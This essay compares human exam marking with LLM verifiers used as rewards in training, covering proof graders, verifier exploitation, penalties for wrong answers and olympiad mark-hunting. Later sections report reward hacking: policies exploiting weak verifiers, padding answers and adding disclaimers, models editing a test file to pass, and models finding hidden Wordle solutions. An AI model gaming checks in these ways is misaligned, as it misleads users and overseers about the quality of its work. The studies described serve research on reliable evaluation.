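Ospanov and colleagues also tried a different way of choosing the mark, called MABGrader, which is a little like an IMO coordination meeting with one model on both sides. The model writes the best case for each mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair one of these marks is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1.

The judge's ratings vary from one try to the next, so the method has to decide which marks deserve another look. It tries each mark once and then always picks the one with the highest priority:

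priority = average rating so far + 0.25 × √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the current round number and n is how many times the judge has rated that mark. Suppose that in round 13 a mark of 2 has an average of 0.80 after four ratings, and a mark of 3 has 0.60 after one. Their priorities are about 1.08 and 1.17, so the judge rates the 3 again. A mark that keeps getting poor ratings soon drops out, and the remaining rounds go to the plausible ones. Statisticians call this a bandit algorithm, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine.

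Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts using ProofGrader's prompt, 16 rounds of the method raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, kappa stayed at 0.66. Gemini's average overmarking fell from 1.33 points to 0.34. Having to defend a low mark may keep a model from settling on the first generous mark it produces. The exact size of these gains is uncertain because the test used only 48 solutions.

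### Tasks that models can mark reliably

MathArena, a platform run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia, began testing models on mathematics contests in early 2025. Human judges marked the models' proofs for the 2025 IMO and USAMO. The official juries marked their submissions to two university contests, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer. MathArena has since retired its contests because models had become too good at them and might have seen the problems in training.

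Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they chose the replacements partly to avoid marking proofs. They consider human marking too slow and expensive, and think model judges may be biased on such difficult work. Model judges now do two easier jobs. The first is to decide whether a final answer is equivalent to the known one, and the judge was right on 99.65% of past responses. The second is to report whether a model claims to have proved a statement that the researchers know to be false, since any such proof must be wrong. On this second job, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistake.

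MathArena requires models to write proofs in Lean. This limits its coverage, because a person selects only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean. Lean also gives no partial credit unless developers build it in, as Kim and Yun did.

### Training against a weak verifier

All these tests measure the marker on a fixed set of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured what happens when a policy is trained using the marker's scores. They tested candidate verifiers on answers from the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the strong one. They trained the policy with each verifier on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, keeping all other settings the same.

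A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verifiers but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered a fixed set of 300 test prompts per domain, and both the verifier and the panel judged the answers.

Some criteria had failed at the previous check but now passed, according to the verifier. These newly credited criteria are what training has apparently just taught the policy. The exploitation rate is the share of them, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

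exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 have just started to pass. All three judges reject the first, two reject the second, and none reject the third. The rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. The second criterion's weight isn't added to the numerator because one judge accepted it, which makes the measure cautious.

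The table compares the verifiers' performance before training with the exploitation rates. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all verdicts in which the verifier passed a criterion that most of the panel would fail.

| Domain and verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
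| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because one counts all verdicts and the other only new passes. Some of the difference would appear even without exploitation, because a criterion that switches from fail to pass is likely to be a borderline case, where verifiers make more mistakes. The rise under the weak verifier, which didn't occur under the strong one, is stronger evidence of exploitation.

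Under the weak verifier, the reward rose steeply in both domains, while the panel's score for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. The HealthBench results were consistent with the panel's. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong verifier kept most of its gain and finished at 0.316.

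Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### What the verifiers let through

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which a verifier gave credit that the whole panel refused. A language model described what had gone wrong in each, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

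- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. It might require both the signs of dehydration and advice on when to see a doctor, for instance, and the answer gave only the signs.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated. It may have inferred a warning from the general tone, or accepted a recommendation without the reason that the criterion asked for.
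- In 29.4%, the answer was about the right topic but didn't make the required claim, or it named a related idea instead.

A human examiner could make any of these mistakes, and the biology examiner who gave a mark for "vasoconstricts" made one much like the last of them. Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent them, because the prompt for these verifiers already said to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, with an exception for lists of examples.

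The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more and more of the answers that verifiers tend to misjudge anyway, and doesn't seem to have learned any unusual trick.

### Why agreement on a fixed sample isn't enough

In the first tests, which compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of medical experts, the weak verifier scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. A developer who saw only these scores might not have expected the outcomes to differ so much, but a small error rate can become a large one.

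Suppose a policy attempting a hard problem writes a correct proof 0.1% of the time, and another 1% of its attempts contain a bluff that the verifier always accepts. The other 98.9% are wrong in ways the verifier catches. On a random sample of all its attempts, the verifier is right 99% of the time.

Now suppose that training makes everything the verifier accepts more likely by the same factor, until the policy writes nothing else. Correct proofs then make up 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, of its attempts. The other 91% are bluffs, so the same verifier is now wrong 91% of the time.

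The fixed sample does give a limit, but only in combination with how far the policy has moved:

error after training ≤ error on the fixed sample × largest factor by which training has made any answer likelier

In the example, the bluff became 91 times as likely, and 1% × 91 is 91%. A KL penalty helps by limiting this factor, but it also hinders learning.

Using a marker to pick the best of 16 attempts is safer than training on its marks, because no answer can become more than 16 times as likely. Ma and colleagues tested ProofGrader in this way on 29 problems from 2025, with 16 proofs by o3 for each problem. Experts marked all 464 proofs. Those ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs and 2.48 for those chosen by a marker that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect". This result favours fine-grained marks and suggests that ProofGrader could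 help to choose training examples. But hundreds of training updates can change an answer's probability by far more than a factor of 16, so the test can't show that ProofGrader would remain reliable as a reward.

Exam boards rarely face this problem within a single exam. Students finish writing before anyone marks their scripts, so a sample of the scripts represents the rest.

### A warning sign without a panel

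A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to tell that training has stopped working, using only the policy itself.

They show the policy the rubric and let it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

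A token is the small piece of text the model produces at each step. If the averages are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The comparison is useful because even the untrained policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. The panel gave those answers 0.75 out of 1 in medicine and 0.65 in science, more than any trained version scored without it.

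The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. The training reward did not reflect this change and was highest at or near the end.

Stopping at the right moment has a limited benefit, however. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, continuing until the training reward peaked left the panel's score only 0.45% to 1.81% below its best, because the score had mostly levelled off instead of falling. Stopping also doesn't remove bad behaviour the policy has already learned.

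### A strong verifier with an incomplete rubric

The gap is also limited because it measures only progress towards the rubric. With the strong verifier, it kept narrowing until the end of training, yet the trained model's answers were worse by another standard.

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the untrained and trained medical policies. The models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

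A stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, but judges without the rubric still chose the trained policy's answer only 37.6% of the time.

The rubrics seem to be partly responsible. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it did slightly worse on the second kind. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could be false or bloated. The way the program adds up the criteria separately causes the same problem.

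The judges' preference depends partly on their instructions. The prompt without the rubric told them to count false claims and mark down long lists containing errors, so they were bound to be harder on a policy that had learned to write longer answers. Still, few patients would want an answer that covers more points but gets more of them wrong.

### Seeds, second markers and panels

A developer can check a verifier with seed items, as exam boards check their examiners, but the seeds go out of date because answers from the untrained policy won't contain many of the bluffs that are common 200 steps later. Useful seeds have to come from the current policy, preferably from answers that have just begun to earn credit, since exploitation shows up there first. Mahmoud and colleagues' regular checks work like this, with the panel acting as senior examiners.

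A second marker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Running the same model again mostly removes random slips. On Trojan-Bench, a majority vote over 16 runs gave a kappa about 5% higher than a single run. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging repeated runs usually brought no consistent gain. On their other set, 90 proofs of problems proposed for the IMO, averaging four different marking procedures reduced the error to 1.11 points, from 1.19 for the best single procedure. Repetition doesn't remove the errors that a verifier makes every time, and a policy can exploit those.

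A panel of models from different companies is better protected against bias, particularly a model's preference for its own work. Its members can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right. Each member of the Scale AI panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but they agreed less well with human experts, with a macro-F1 of about 80. That is similar to how well human graders agree with each other, so the panel is a reasonable reference.

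A developer could also use the whole panel as the verifier, but this would cost much more, and the policy would start learning which faulty answers all three models accept. The panel would no longer be an independent check, so the developer would need a different one.

IMO coordination offers limited protection against marks that are too high, because team leaders mostly argue for higher marks. During training, a verifier needs someone to look for faults in the answers it has just rewarded.

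### Training the marker as well

Developers can also train the verifier to find such faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this at DeepSeek for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model that writes and checks proofs. Experts scored model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to list a proof's faults and give a score. The closer its score was to the experts', the higher its reward.

A verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while listing faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the checking model, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

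The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that wrote proofs. As the policy improved, the researchers trained the verifier further on new proofs that were harder to judge. Experts helped to score these at first. Later the researchers relied on many repeated checks, and gave each proof the lowest score for which enough of the reported faults had been confirmed. This addresses the weakness of a fixed sample, because the verifier keeps being trained on what the policy currently writes. The process is similar to holding a new standardisation meeting whenever the scripts change.

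Ospanov and colleagues tried a cheaper kind of training. They had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in correct proofs, then criticise and revise each proof until it fitted a chosen mark. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs agreed well with the intended marks (kappa 0.78). The researchers then trained two small models on 200 such proofs. When given a marking scheme and a reference solution, Qwen3.5-9B improved its kappa from 0.02 to 0.35, and its marks went from 3.2 points too high to 0.3 points too high. The 27-billion-parameter version improved its kappa from 0.36 to 0.47. Both models remained far below the experts. Some of the training proofs were for the same USAMO problems as the human-marked set, which may have made the task easier.

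Planted errors could supply any number of seed items, each with a known mark. But these items would cover only the errors that Claude generated, and a policy in training may produce others.

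## Scoring wrong answers and blanks

Even a perfectly accurate marker can encourage bluffing if a wrong answer earns the same as a blank. Most of the schemes described so far have this weakness. Scottish markers never deduct marks, olympiad graders deduct them only from nearly complete solutions, and a right-or-wrong training reward is 0 for anything that isn't correct. Someone who doesn't know the answer may as well guess, because on a one-mark question a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 marks on average, and a blank earns none.

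A chatbot's wrong guess can mislead the person who asked, which doesn't happen in an exam. Developers therefore have more reason than examiners to want blanks, which for a chatbot usually means answering "I don't know".

### The break-even point

The usual remedy is to subtract marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k marks. Someone with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)k marks from answering. To make this positive only when p is above some threshold t, the penalty has to be:

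k = t ÷ (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 marks. A student who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 marks from answering, so they should leave the question blank. The expected score is 0 at 75% and 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 at 90%.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected marks at 60% confidence | Expected marks at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
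| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0 |

An examiner who dislikes negative marks can get the same effect by giving t marks for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a student who is 60% sure of an answer gets 0.75 marks for leaving the question blank and an average of 0.6 for answering it. The two versions rank students identically, because adding 3 to each question's score in the first and dividing by 4 gives the second.

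### The SAT's correction for guessing

The SAT, an American university entrance test, had a mild penalty for wrong answers until January 2016. Its multiple-choice questions had five options, and each wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, according to Test Innovators' *The Math Behind the SSAT's Wrong Answer Penalty*. The threshold for answering was therefore 0.2, the chance that a blind guess is right. Loewen, in *Revising the SAT To Make It Even Worse*, imagines a student who marks "B" for all 100 questions without reading them. He gets about 20 right and 80 wrong, for a score of 20 − 80 ÷ 4 = 0. Loewen puts "penalty" in quotation marks because the student neither gains nor loses by guessing.

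Guessing raises the expected score of a student who can rule out some options. With one option ruled out, a guess adds an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points, and with three ruled out it adds about 0.38. Tutors therefore taught students to guess only if they could eliminate at least one option.

Education Week (2014) reported that the aim of dropping the deduction was to remove some of the strategy from test-taking. The blog post *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026) recalls that people wrongly saw the deduction as a penalty for guessing, and that it may have confused candidates. A critic of the test quoted in Fortune's *The real reason behind the SAT revamp* (2014) saw a commercial motive, because the SAT was losing candidates to the ACT, a rival test with no such deduction.

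The main objection was that more guessing would make scores noisier. EdSurge's *Do New SAT Scoring Rules Reward Guessing* (2014) quotes a piece in which the journalist Walt Hickey argued this. Suppose a student knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 blindly. The guesses add 8 marks on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so students with equal knowledge can finish several marks apart. But a deduction removes this luck only if students respond by leaving questions blank. If they guess anyway, it increases the standard deviation to about 3.2.

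A deduction also puts cautious students at a disadvantage. If a student can rule out two of the five options on 30 questions, guessing on all of them gains 5 points on average. A classmate with the same knowledge who leaves them blank gains nothing, so the score partly measures willingness to guess. Without the deduction, everyone can follow the same advice to answer every question. That seems a good enough reason to accept some extra noise in the scores of a test that millions of teenagers take.

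### Why language models guess

Chatbots often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this problem to how models are scored.

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern the model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

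The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Suppose two models answer the same 70 out of 100 questions correctly. Model A writes "I don't know" for the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets 3 of them right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, B scores 73 and A scores 70, even though B gave 27 wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, A still scores 70 and B scores 73 − 81 = −8.

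Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model judge rates answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers want to do well on these benchmarks, so their training favours guessing, and adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh this. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize errors and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers, whereas a hidden threshold forces developers to guess how cautious the model should be.

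The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the link to developers' behaviour is less certain. A list of scoring rules is only indirect evidence of how companies train their models, and a company could train with a penalty while publishing plain accuracy scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives scoring a smaller role, arguing that it amplifies a level of hallucination that basic limits and flawed data would cause anyway. The two accounts are compatible, because better scoring can lead a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a false birthday without teaching it the right date.

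Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. Some errors matter more than others, a single biography can contain several errors, and people also show doubt by hedging, omitting a detail or asking a question.

A model also has to follow the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests whether open models do this. A model that declines the same 30 questions whether the threshold is 50% or 90% is abstaining but not following the threshold.

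The marker has to recognise abstentions. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1947". If the marker accepts this when 1947 is right and treats it as a blank when 1947 is wrong, the model can guess without risking a penalty, much like a student who lists several answers. One of the grading rules in that study prevents this by treating any reply whose first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" as an abstention, whatever else the reply contains. A hedged answer therefore gets no credit even if it is correct.

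### Training with a penalty

The simplest training reward of this kind gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets the threshold at 50% for every question. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would calculate for some groups of eight attempts.

| Group | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 2 abstain, 5 wrong | Right-or-wrong | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
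| 1 right, 2 abstain, 5 wrong | 1, 0, −1 | 2.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 right, 2 abstain, 1 wrong | 1, 0, −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 1 abstains, 7 wrong | 1, 0, −1 | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The penalty works as intended in the second and third rows, where GRPO reinforces abstaining when most attempts are wrong and discourages it when most are right. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the single "I don't know" in the last row gets as much reinforcement as a lone correct answer among seven failures, whatever the size of the penalty.

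A policy can therefore learn to abstain from hard problems before it learns to solve them. Suppose it solves 30% of a certain kind of problem and could reach 80% with practice. At first, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better, although answering would earn 0.6 after practice.

A policy that almost always abstains is hard to train out of it. If the policy abstains 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions and so provide no training signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and describes it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. A KL penalty doesn't reliably reverse the collapse. In a simple model where the policy abstains with probability a, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25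 when a is 0.5 to about 0.01 when a is 0.99.

The collapse isn't inevitable. The same paper notes that some researchers have reported success with the three-level reward, while others have run into an "abstention trap" or vanishing training signals.

*TIAR* proposes basing the reward for abstaining on how often the policy's other attempts at the question succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if they all fail and 0 if half succeed. Answering also earns 0 on average at a 50% success rate, so the break-even point stays there, but the policy has a stronger incentive to abstain from very hard questions. That suits questions about facts the model has never seen, but it would seem to make the model more likely to abstain too early on problems it might still learn to solve.

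### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to make the policy answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. With equal weights, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the policy is right 30% of the time and states 0.3, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. If it states 0.9, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27. For any probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p², so the policy also earns more by being right more often.

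If the Brier term counted double, an honest policy with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12. It could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0. For this reason, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, which recommends a similar repair, concludes that correctness must have more weight than the confidence term.

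Damani and colleagues found that training with right-or-wrong rewards alone often made stated confidence less accurate and increased wrong answers in other subjects. Their method improved both accuracy and calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. It has two practical advantages over a penalty: the policy keeps attempting hard problems, so it can still learn from its successes, and users can decide after training how confident the model must be for an answer to be shown. A medical service could hide answers below 95% confidence, while someone doing a crossword might want to see them all.

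### Cautious students and overconfident policies

A student may have good reasons to ignore a penalty's threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong answer loses 3, and a student with one question left is one mark short of a pass. Even at 40% confidence she should answer, because a blank means she fails. Another student has exactly the pass mark and is 85% sure of his answer. Answering would gain him 0.4 marks on average, but he should leave a blank, because he doesn't need the extra mark and a mistake would fail him. Temperament can also weaken or strengthen a penalty's effect.

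A policy trained on average reward has no pass mark, and over thousands of questions even a gain of 0.06 per guess can affect what it learns. The better it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the better it can respond to a penalty. Suppose it is right 70% of the time and the threshold is 75%. If all its answers look equally reliable, its best option is to leave every question blank and score 0. If it can separate them into two equal groups, one 95% right and the other 45% right, it can answer only the first group and average 0.4 marks across all the questions.

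Training with a penalty for wrong answers corrects overconfidence on the kinds of question used in training, because the reward depends on whether the answers are right. The policy may still be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. If it answers them with 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, it loses 0.6 marks per answer on average.

### First Proof's third batch

In a public trial in October 2026, First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems on research mathematics, introduced negative scoring for wrong proofs to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. The Sociable reported that in the first batch, in February, public systems had confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI shared its own ten attempts, and in *First Proof submissions* (2026) it considered at least five likely to be correct but was no longer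 confident in another.

In First Proof's third batch, five systems had 24 hours and one attempt at each of ten problems. About 30 experts reviewed the anonymised solutions and scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately (*Third Batch*, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a problem without a submission scored 0, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

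The only system that abstained was Siege, a set of instructions from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5, which declined five problems and got three of the other five right. The last column of the table gives a simplified total that counts every submission as 1 or −1, although the referees could also give scores in between.

| System | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Declined | Simplified total |
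|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Despite the threat of negative scores, 22 of the 45 submissions were not correct. Referees found major errors in every submission from Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model. The better systems also had weaknesses. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

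There was no comparison run without the penalty, so Siege's five blanks may reflect its instructions or its model more than the scoring rule. Blanks can also have nothing to do with confidence. In Vals AI's *Proof Bench*, nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it scores near the bottom because it usually runs out of turns before submitting anything.

The penalty puts Siege ahead of MerLean in the simplified totals. But First Proof's press release gives the leading results as the number of problems solved, 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10. By that count, MerLean beats Siege 4 to 3, and a wrong proof scores the same as a blank.

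## How students and trained policies respond to the same scheme

A penalty for wrong answers is meant to change how people behave in an exam. Marks for unfinished work can also change their behavior, usually unintentionally. This effect is vEnhance's main objection to generous olympiad schemes, and is separate from whether they rank contestants fairly.

### Exploitable schemes

He calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it encourages contestants to do anything other than solve as many problems as they can. Nobody can know the scheme for an unseen problem, so "knowing" it means something like having read 100 earlier schemes by the same author. If graders stick to 0+ and 7− scores, this knowledge is nearly useless. Contestants who try to solve the problems will earn the few small marks available along the way.

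vEnhance points out that an olympiad is a repeated game. Each year's marking schemes resemble earlier ones, so coaches can prepare next year's students to earn the points that graders give this year. If an olympiad took place only once, its scheme would only have to rank the scripts correctly.

A contestant who knows that graders usually split "find all" problems in half can go straight to the easier half. A beginner who doesn't expect to solve anything may work out the cases n = 1 and n = 2 with no intention of going further. Even a strong contestant may give up on solving Problem 3 and look for easy marks in it instead.

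In another of his examples, Alice and Bob both see that coordinates could in principle solve a geometry problem. Alice realises the calculation is too ugly to finish in time and drops it. Bob starts anyway, gets stuck after five pages, and writes that simplifying gives the desired result. By tradition, neither gets any marks for the coordinates. If Bob's pages earned marks, coaches would have to teach students like Alice to begin calculations they knew they couldn't finish.

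The usual defense of small marks is that they encourage beginners. Many real solutions also begin with small cases, and a grader can't tell from a script whether the contestant meant to go on. According to vEnhance, generous schemes tend to be exploitable because each extra item is one more thing to hunt for. But a generous scheme isn't always exploitable. Three points for a lemma that takes an hour to prove is generous, but contestants can earn them only by doing serious work on the problem.

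### Publishing the scheme

Chen publishes the full USEMO schemes every year and is comfortable doing so because he thinks they can't be exploited. He once thought the IMO should do the same, but now says, under his username vEnhance, that he would hesitate. When he saw the 2018 item about a term that couldn't be zero, his first thought was that he would have to tell his students about it.

Secrecy is a poor remedy, though. The team leaders approve the IMO's schemes, so every country sends someone who has read them. Keeping the schemes from everyone else mainly helps students whose coaches talk to a leader.

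### Why effort moves to what the marker measures

Economists have a general explanation for mark-hunting. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina had given her students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

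Suppose a teacher spends m hours on skills that the test measures and u hours on skills that it doesn't. Each measured hour adds b to her pay, and the burden of the work, C, depends only on her total hours. She then chooses m and u to maximise:

b × m − C(m + u)

An extra hour is equally tiring whichever skill she teaches, but only hours spent on the measured skill earn her anything. So for any positive b, however small, her best choice is u = 0.

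Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. The result assumes that people do a certain amount of work willingly and don't mind how they divide it. A bonus does less harm when the measured and unmeasured work support each other, for example if it is easier to teach students to think once they have mastered the basics.

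Much like trained policies, contestants divide their effort over four and a half hours between solving problems and collecting partial marks. A strict scheme gives so little credit for incomplete solutions that few contestants will try for partial marks.

Training has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because a policy learns nothing from a constant reward under GRPO. A developer can come closest by preserving what the model already does well, for instance with a KL penalty. The small medical models trained on a plain sum of criteria gave less appropriate answers after training than before.

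### Thousands of attempts and free paragraphs

A contestant who takes part in three IMOs hands in at most 18 solutions, while each of those medical training runs produced 153,600 answers. Suppose a certain trick turns up by chance in one answer out of 10,000. The contestant has about a 0.2% chance of ever producing it. The training run will contain about 15 examples, and GRPO will reinforce each one that scores above its group's average.

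Students don't have to find a trick by chance, since a coach can explain it in one sentence. But someone has to notice the trick first, and it has to be worth remembering, whereas a policy can learn from gains too small for any coach to care about.

More attempts can help a model find a way to cheat even when its weights don't change. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They could cheat by finding the hidden solution, and those that did often needed several games to discover how. Training does seem to make cheating more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. The one trained with reinforcement learning cheated substantially more, but this is only one pair of models.

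Writing more also takes up a student's time, so Bob's five pages leave him less for the other two problems. A policy loses nothing by adding a paragraph unless the reward takes length into account. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a policy can meet a criterion such as "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" by adding a stock disclaimer, without reasoning about safety. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work in which models fooled the verifier by adding long evaluations of their own answers, whereas an IMO contestant would get no marks for praising the rigour of their own proof.

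*Eat Your Precision* (2026) puts a price on the extra text. Coverage is the usual rubric score, and precision measures how much of the answer is both necessary and correct. The reward combines them:

reward = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

Suppose padding raises an answer's coverage from 0.6 to 0.7 but lowers its precision from 0.9 to 0.4. The reward falls from 0.72 to about 0.51, whereas a plain rubric score would rise. This reward is more selective than a length limit because it doesn't penalize a long answer if the user needs all of it. But it requires a judge to decide what the user needs, and the judge can be wrong.

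### Habits instead of aims

Most students want something besides marks. They may enjoy mathematics or find mark-hunting embarrassing, and this limits how far they will go to gain marks. During training, a policy changes only in response to the reward, but it starts with habits from its earlier training, and these can greatly affect how it responds to the scheme.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine numbers to reach a target, such as 20 + 3 × 5 = 35. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files and gets the reward if the test passes. The researchers separately checked whether the expression solved the original puzzle.

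Of the eight models trained this way, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although cheating would have earned the same reward.

Next, the researchers took models that hadn't cheated and trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated without being asked when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples, Qwen's cheating stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

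Policies can therefore differ in their responses to the same scheme as much as students do. Developers can benefit from checking the examples a model imitates before worrying about the reward.

### Learning a hidden scheme from scores

IMO contestants usually don't see the marking scheme and have only six marks a year to infer it from. A policy normally isn't given its rubric either. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, the policy received only the question, while the judge also received the rubric and the source passage. This makes sense because users won't attach a rubric to their questions.

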